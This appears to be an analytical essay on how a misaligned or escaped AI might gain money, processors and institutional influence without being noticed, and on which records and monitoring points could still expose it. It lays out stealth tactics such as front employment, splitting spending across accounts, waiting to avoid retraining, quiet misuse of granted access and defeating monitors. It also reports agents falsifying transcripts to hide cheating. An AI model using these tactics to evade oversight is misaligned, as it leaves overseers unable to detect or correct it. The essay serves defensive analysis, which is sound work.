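An AI that wanted to avoid attention would choose transactions that seem routine to the other party, such as an engineer raising a paying customer's limit, an employer getting good work from a remote programmer, or a bank handling the wages. The engineer, employer and bank all keep accurate records but have no reason to examine them closely. The claim that power-seeking is visible early is easy to support with OpenAI's agents, which made little effort to hide from people, but much harder to support for an AI that chooses its methods because they attract little notice.

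### Five strategies

Each of these strategies works by breaking one step between a trace and a warning.

| Strategy | Step it defeats | What remains | What it costs the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning lawfully through fronts | Recognising, because every payment has an ordinary explanation | Bank entries, contracts, tax returns and the people who lent their names | Slow growth, and a share of the income for accomplices |
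| Splitting holdings into small parts | Reading, because no part is large enough to attract a check | Links between the parts, such as shared timing or habits | Separate names and accounts for each part |
| Waiting until strong enough | Leaving a trace, because there are few acts to record | The developer's training records, test results and any written plans | Time, and the risk of being retrained or overtaken |
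| Using access already granted | Recognising, because the logs show an authorised system at work | Those logs, and the effects on budgets, suppliers and decisions | Dependence on what the institution owns and on its trust |
| Moving faster than anyone reads | Acting in time | Usually almost everything | Alarms, and little benefit wherever people set the pace |

The closest human precedent for earning quietly is North Korea's remote workers, who did real jobs for ordinary wages, although their use of stolen identities made the scheme illegal. The hypothetical AI with fifty remote jobs earned $4.8 million a year, which would rent about 220 processors around the clock if each cost $2.50 an hour. The AI could run many copies of a capable model on them, but it would not be a large cloud customer.

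Splitting works well against rules with thresholds. Suppose a cloud provider reviews any customer that spends more than $100,000 a month. An AI that spent $1 million a month evenly through twenty accounts would stay below the threshold in each. The accounts would still serve a common purpose, and might start the same software within minutes of one another. But someone would need records from all twenty to see the connection, and in the Archegos case the banks went a long time without comparing theirs.

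Hardware limits how small the parts can be. A cybersecurity director interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said that running one of the most advanced models takes at least 8 to 16 processors, and 72 or more for some designs. An AI with 1,000 processors could run at most 125 copies, or no more than 13 if each copy needs 72.

Fast attacks leave the most evidence. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports testimony about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed a human attacker towards the utility's industrial network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Thousands of failed logins are easy to find the next morning, but by then it would have been too late to prevent a break-in if one of the passwords had worked.

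An AI can only move this fast when it is dealing with a machine. A bank may hold an unusual transfer for days, new hardware has to be physically delivered, and a potential recruit may not read an email for hours. Speed therefore helps most with intrusion, and much less with getting money or persuading people.

### Hiding and growing pull against each other

In *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, Alexey Turchin, who writes about existential risks, argues that an escaped AI has three conflicting tasks: hiding from people and other AIs, improving itself, and gathering resources such as money, allies and processors. Large training runs would make it easier to notice, but without them it would have no advantage over other AIs. Gathering resources would also expose it and take time away from improving itself. It could do these tasks one at a time, but it would be competing with AI companies that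 don't need to hide. Turchin compares it to an AI start-up that also has to conceal its owners and goals.

One reader objected that training runs are not hard to keep secret, since outsiders know no details of the runs at several small AI companies. The reply was that the data centre supplier presumably knows who the customer is. That is probably true, but the supplier might know the customer only as a start-up with a website and a bank account.

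According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. At $2.50 per processor per hour, using 10,000 processors for three months would cost about $55 million, more than eleven years of income from the fifty jobs. On these rough figures, an AI funded only by modest wages could keep itself running but could not train a competitive successor.

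However, training gets cheaper. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, the $55 million run would cost about $6 million after two years. By then the AI could have saved $9.6 million, if it had no other expenses and could keep up with the industry's methods. So it could probably reach today's level of ability without becoming a conspicuous customer, but the leading companies would have advanced too. Turchin's conflict is serious for an AI that has to outgrow everyone else, but much milder for one that needs only a fixed level of ability to do what it wants.

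A 2024 debate on the forum LessWrong raised the same issue about AI agents that copy themselves between computers and support themselves without human help. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, doubted that they would be a major threat. He expected them to live on the fringes of society, fighting off attempts to shut them down while trying to keep pace with the leading laboratories on far fewer processors. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research answered that they would have a vast supply of skilled labour, which no human organisation had ever had. Ngo replied that the more labour they had, the easier they would be to detect and shut down. He accepted that their crimes might be hard to stop, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for processors.

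Hjalmar Wijk of METR was less confident. He suggested that rogue AIs organised as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, could plausibly survive a determined effort to remove them, as hacker networks and insurgencies often have. He made no claim that they would win. He thought the world could shut them out of most of the supply of processors, and that survival alone would not let them take over. (Wijk and Greenblatt were later two of the three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face.)

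Ngo and Wijk can both be right, because noticing a group of AIs is much easier than eliminating it. Suppose there are 50 cells, and each has an independent 10% chance of being discovered in a year. The chance that someone discovers at least one is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%,

yet on average 45 of the 50 would survive the year. Splitting up protects the group but makes total secrecy very unlikely. One discovered cell is enough for a warning, provided that the people who find it realise they are looking at an AI and don't record it as one more case of fraud. If the cells shared software or habits, the first discovery could also lead to others.

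METR published its own analysis of what it called rogue replication in November 2024. Joshua Clymer, Wijk and Beth Barnes found no decisive barrier to a large population of self-supporting AI agents. They estimated that agents with 5% of the market in one kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that competent agents could probably hide most of their computing clusters. But the three disagreed about how important the threat was. The fraud would also leave thousands of victims with a reason to complain. An AI trying to be as quiet as possible would have to give up such income and grow more slowly.

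At the time, models could do many of the separate tasks in replication but not the whole sequence. By May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) had shown models completing the sequence on their own in controlled tests, and warned that once copies spread there would be "no single off switch". There is no confirmed case outside a test.

Replication would also make the remaining AIs harder to find. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that copies better at evading detection would outcompete the rest. Suppose there are 100 copies, half careless and half careful, and each search finds 80% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones. The first search finds 45% of the copies. Of the 55 left, 45 are careful, so the second search finds only about 23% of the remainder, even though no copy has learned anything in the meantime. The first search therefore gives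 the clearest warning, and a later fall in discoveries could mean that the problem is nearly over or that only the careful copies remain.

### Whether it pays to wait

An AI could put off the conflict between hiding and growing by doing very little until it was strong enough to succeed. Yampolskiy imagines an AI that can wait for decades, leaving almost nothing for a bank or a security team to find. The argument is weaker for an AI that its developer still controls, because while it waits, the developer might retrain it, which could change its goals, or replace it with a newer model.

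Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that the developer does one of these things or discovers what the AI is planning. After a year, the AI has a 54% chance of still being in place with the same goals. If an attempt today had a 10% chance of success, waiting a year would be worthwhile only if the later attempt had more than about an 18.5% chance. An AI that improved quickly might easily exceed that, but one that was about to be replaced might act early despite poor odds.

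An AI that has escaped no longer risks being retrained, but it could fall behind the leading companies. If they doubled their resources every year while its own stayed the same, the ratio of its resources to theirs would fall to one thirty-second of its starting value in five years. The defenders looking for it would also have better AI tools each year.

These pressures give some reason to expect early, clumsy attempts by AIs that misjudge their chances or think they are running out of time. Different AIs would probably make different choices, and one acting too early would be enough to alert people to the problem. But an AI capable of winning would probably also be good at judging when to act. The early attempts would then come from weaker systems, and people might respond by training away the behaviour they could see while a more patient system stayed quiet.

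Waiting is most attractive to an AI when other people are already increasing its power, because it then loses very little by not gathering more itself. An AI that works in a company's finance department may get wider permissions every year because it does the job well, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

The developer of a waiting AI holds almost all the evidence of it: training records, safety test results and the model's written reasoning. Developers can also stage an opportunity for a model to misbehave and see whether it does, although recent models are often good at recognising tests.

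### Where one resource becomes another

The best reply to the case for stealth is that an AI must convert most gains into something else before it can use them. To turn money into computing power, for example, it has to buy or rent processors. It may also have to pay staff or buy advertising and other forms of influence, and someone new records each of these transactions.

This helps with a problem that weakened the earlier calculations, which is that many acts of the same kind can all fall into the same blind spot. Suppose there is a 30% chance that banks know what an AI-run customer looks like. If they don't, another hundred bank transfers will not help. But a cloud company and an employer might fail for different reasons, and if each also has a 30% chance of knowing what to look for, the chance that at least one of the three does is

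1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

This is optimistic, because all three could easily miss the same thing. None of them currently has much reason to ask whether a paying customer is an AI.

Processors look like the best conversion point to watch. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, which makes it easier to track. A few factories also produce nearly all the most advanced chips. But smuggled chips may leave no formal records for financial or supply-chain investigators to find. And since a trained model can run on a few processors, even a small untracked supply could keep an AI going. Tracking large data centres would therefore be more useful for limiting an AI's growth than for finding every copy of it.

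Hiring is a less dependable source of evidence. Barnett thinks that a government would struggle to recruit top AI researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing, because so few people can advance the field. An AI that tried to recruit them would have the same difficulty. But if it could do the research itself, it would not need to hire anyone, and there would be no recruitment to detect.

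*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that gaining it is "virtually indistinguishable" from being able to gain resources. The exchange is technically easy, but the seller still knows what they supplied, roughly when, and often where it went. To turn cryptocurrency into a working data centre, an AI would have to buy from many suppliers, and the public ledger may connect some of them.

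### Watching the companies that run advanced models

Bollinger's team thinks access to advanced models is the most promising conversion point, and would watch traffic to the few companies that run them. They argue that models increasingly get their abilities from long reasoning during use, as well as from training. An agent therefore needs constant access to powerful processors, and each step of its reasoning has to pass through a provider that could notice it. They cite projections that running models would take about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from a third in 2023.

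Watching commercial providers could plausibly expose an agent that rents its intelligence from them, but such an agent could be a very small customer. The study estimates that a highly active agent might produce five million tokens (short pieces of text) a day for about $75, or around $27,000 a year. A small software company might spend that much without anyone finding it odd. A thousand such agents would cost about $27 million a year, and a provider would probably want to know who a customer of that size was. Watching providers should therefore work better against a large operation than a small one, unless the large one is split across many accounts.

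The argument is weaker for an AI that runs on its own servers and sends no requests to these companies. The study's figure of eight to sixteen processors also weakens the idea of a narrow chokepoint, because that is only one or two ordinary AI servers, which many companies rent out. One participant in the 2024 debate said they had rented three eight-processor servers the previous week without an identity check. Only a few companies sell access to the best models, but far more could unknowingly host a stolen or freely available one.

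A software engineer interviewed for the study said that models running on machines costing less than $5,000 have "extremely limited" reasoning. This limit gives watchers some protection for now, but that protection will fade if the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling as fast as Barnett's sources estimate. The opportunity to detect AIs this way may already be closing, according to the study.

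The providers can monitor this traffic much better than outsiders can, because they can read their customers' requests as well as count them. Anthropic caught the Chinese hacking campaign of 2025 this way.

### Power without an exchange

All of this assumes the AI has to obtain something from outside. Bollinger and colleagues describe what they call institutional compromise, in which an institution gives an AI access to important systems and the AI goes beyond what anyone intended. In their hypothetical case, an AI that managed a defence ministry's supplies never bought a processor or broke into a server, because the ministry had already provided everything it needed. There was therefore no conversion point and no new record-keeper.

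They consider this the nearer-term problem because it requires no ability that AI systems lack today. Their small example is from December 2025, when Amazon Web Services asked a coding agent to fix a routine bug. The agent chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. There is no sign that the agent was seeking power, and the damage was obvious within minutes. The harder case is an AI whose choices never break anything but gradually leave people less able to make their own decisions.

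People make this easier by relaxing their oversight. The study found that as agents prove useful, their operators check the results less critically, lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. An investigator might therefore learn more from how often staff overrule an AI than from the AI's own logs. If managers rejected one recommendation in ten during its first year and one in a thousand during its third, either the AI had become much better or the managers had stopped reading its recommendations.

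Outsiders could look for effects in public records. An institution's spending might shift to fewer suppliers, its budget might depart from its stated strategy, or a series of small contract changes might widen what the AI is allowed to do. Many of these records go back decades, so investigators would have a good baseline. But a new minister or a cost-cutting programme could produce the same changes. Someone would have to judge whether the institution was still doing what its leaders wanted, and those leaders might rely on the AI for their information.

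In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) calls AI that deceives people while appearing to help "a new kind of insider threat". The comparison is useful because organisations already have defences against insiders, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. These controls can work even when nobody recognises a bad motive. They would be weaker if both approvals came from copies of the same model.

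How far an AI could get without leaving its institution depends on where it works. An AI that managed a hospital's supplies could do serious harm but would have no obvious path to decisive power. If it wanted processors, it would have to acquire them from outside, and Bollinger's team points out that it would then leave the external traces it had avoided. An AI inside an army or an AI company might never need outside resources. An AI company already has the processors, pays for the electricity and is building the next model.

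In 2024, Ngo was more worried about AIs subverting important institutions than about AIs surviving after they escape, because people would deliberately put millions of possibly misaligned models to work, some of them on very sensitive tasks. His scepticism in that debate was about escape, and his argument that growth attracts attention is much less reassuring about AIs that people have chosen to trust.

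### How good agents are at hiding

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) found that the agents inside leading AI companies were much weaker at stealth than at engineering, and could not have hidden a large unauthorised operation from a company actively looking for one. METR thought the agents might have been able to start a small one, and expected such operations to become substantially harder to remove within months.

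The study had better access than any earlier one, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their best internal models and read the models' reasoning. But each company could withdraw without anyone being told, and could ask METR to remove details. METR also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the conclusions.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a related experiment that suggests why hiding was still difficult. A researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misaligned AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors did not cover the researcher's own notes, and if they had, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for current models because they have to do their hardest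 thinking in writing.

That protection lasts only as long as people can read what the models write. According to Liu, a senator at the hearing asked Hobbhahn when AI systems might start to communicate in ways that people can't reliably follow. He answered "Minus 12 months" and said that researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and not fully understandable. Reasoning can be odd in places and still reveal a plan, so this is consistent with METR's finding, but it suggests that the evidence could get worse quite quickly.

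The Hugging Face attack came after METR's tests. Liu reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by falsifying transcripts.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave a much more alarming assessment in August. She wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expected leading agents to be capable of setting up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within about six months, by roughly February 2027. She thought the agents could then compromise the systems meant to find them and draw in newer models, while the company kept paying for everything. She did not predict a takeover within six months.

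Cotra also noted that the agents had not tried very hard to be sneaky, and thought they could easily have been sneakier if they had focused on human investigators instead of the automated scorer. She was therefore unsure whether people would get another warning this clear. Her forecast is a personal judgement, and to get from a hidden operation to control of a company, an agent would have to do many things that none has yet done. METR's spring report found no case outside artificial tests in which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power. But her forecast fits METR's other findings reasonably well, since METR also expected fast improvement.

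All this evidence comes from agents that people caught or tested. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim raised the concern that companies may never report many incidents publicly. A well-hidden operation would also be missing from the companies' own records, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

### The least watched route

If an AI can choose how to gain power, the quality of the evidence on the route it chooses matters more than the average across routes. Suppose it could gain the same amount of power through money, with a 60% chance of discovery, through intrusion, with a 40% chance, or by winning an institution's trust, with a 5% chance. The average is 35%, but a well-informed AI would choose the third route and face only a 5% chance. Raising the chance of discovery for money to 90% would make no difference to that AI, while raising it for trust to 25% would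 make discovery five times as likely.

However, the AI would need to know which route defenders watched least, and it might not. Defenders publish little about their monitoring, and an AI that tested a bank's or a cloud company's defences would risk exposing itself. Even a newly escaped AI that knew a great deal about computer security might know very little about which customers its cloud provider had started to review.

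The routes are also not fully interchangeable. If an AI had to win someone's trust and then move money as well, it would have to avoid discovery twice. With the same invented figures, and assuming the two chances are independent, the chance that someone discovers it is

1 − (0.95 × 0.4) = 62%.

The least watched route matters most when it is enough on its own. For an escaped AI it usually won't be, because the AI would still have to use its influence or stolen passwords to get processors, which somebody sells or owns. An AI working inside an AI company, an army or a government might well need no other route. Better monitoring of banks and cloud companies would do little to expose that AI, but it could still slow down an AI outside such institutions, which would have to earn less, move smaller sums and spend more time hiding.
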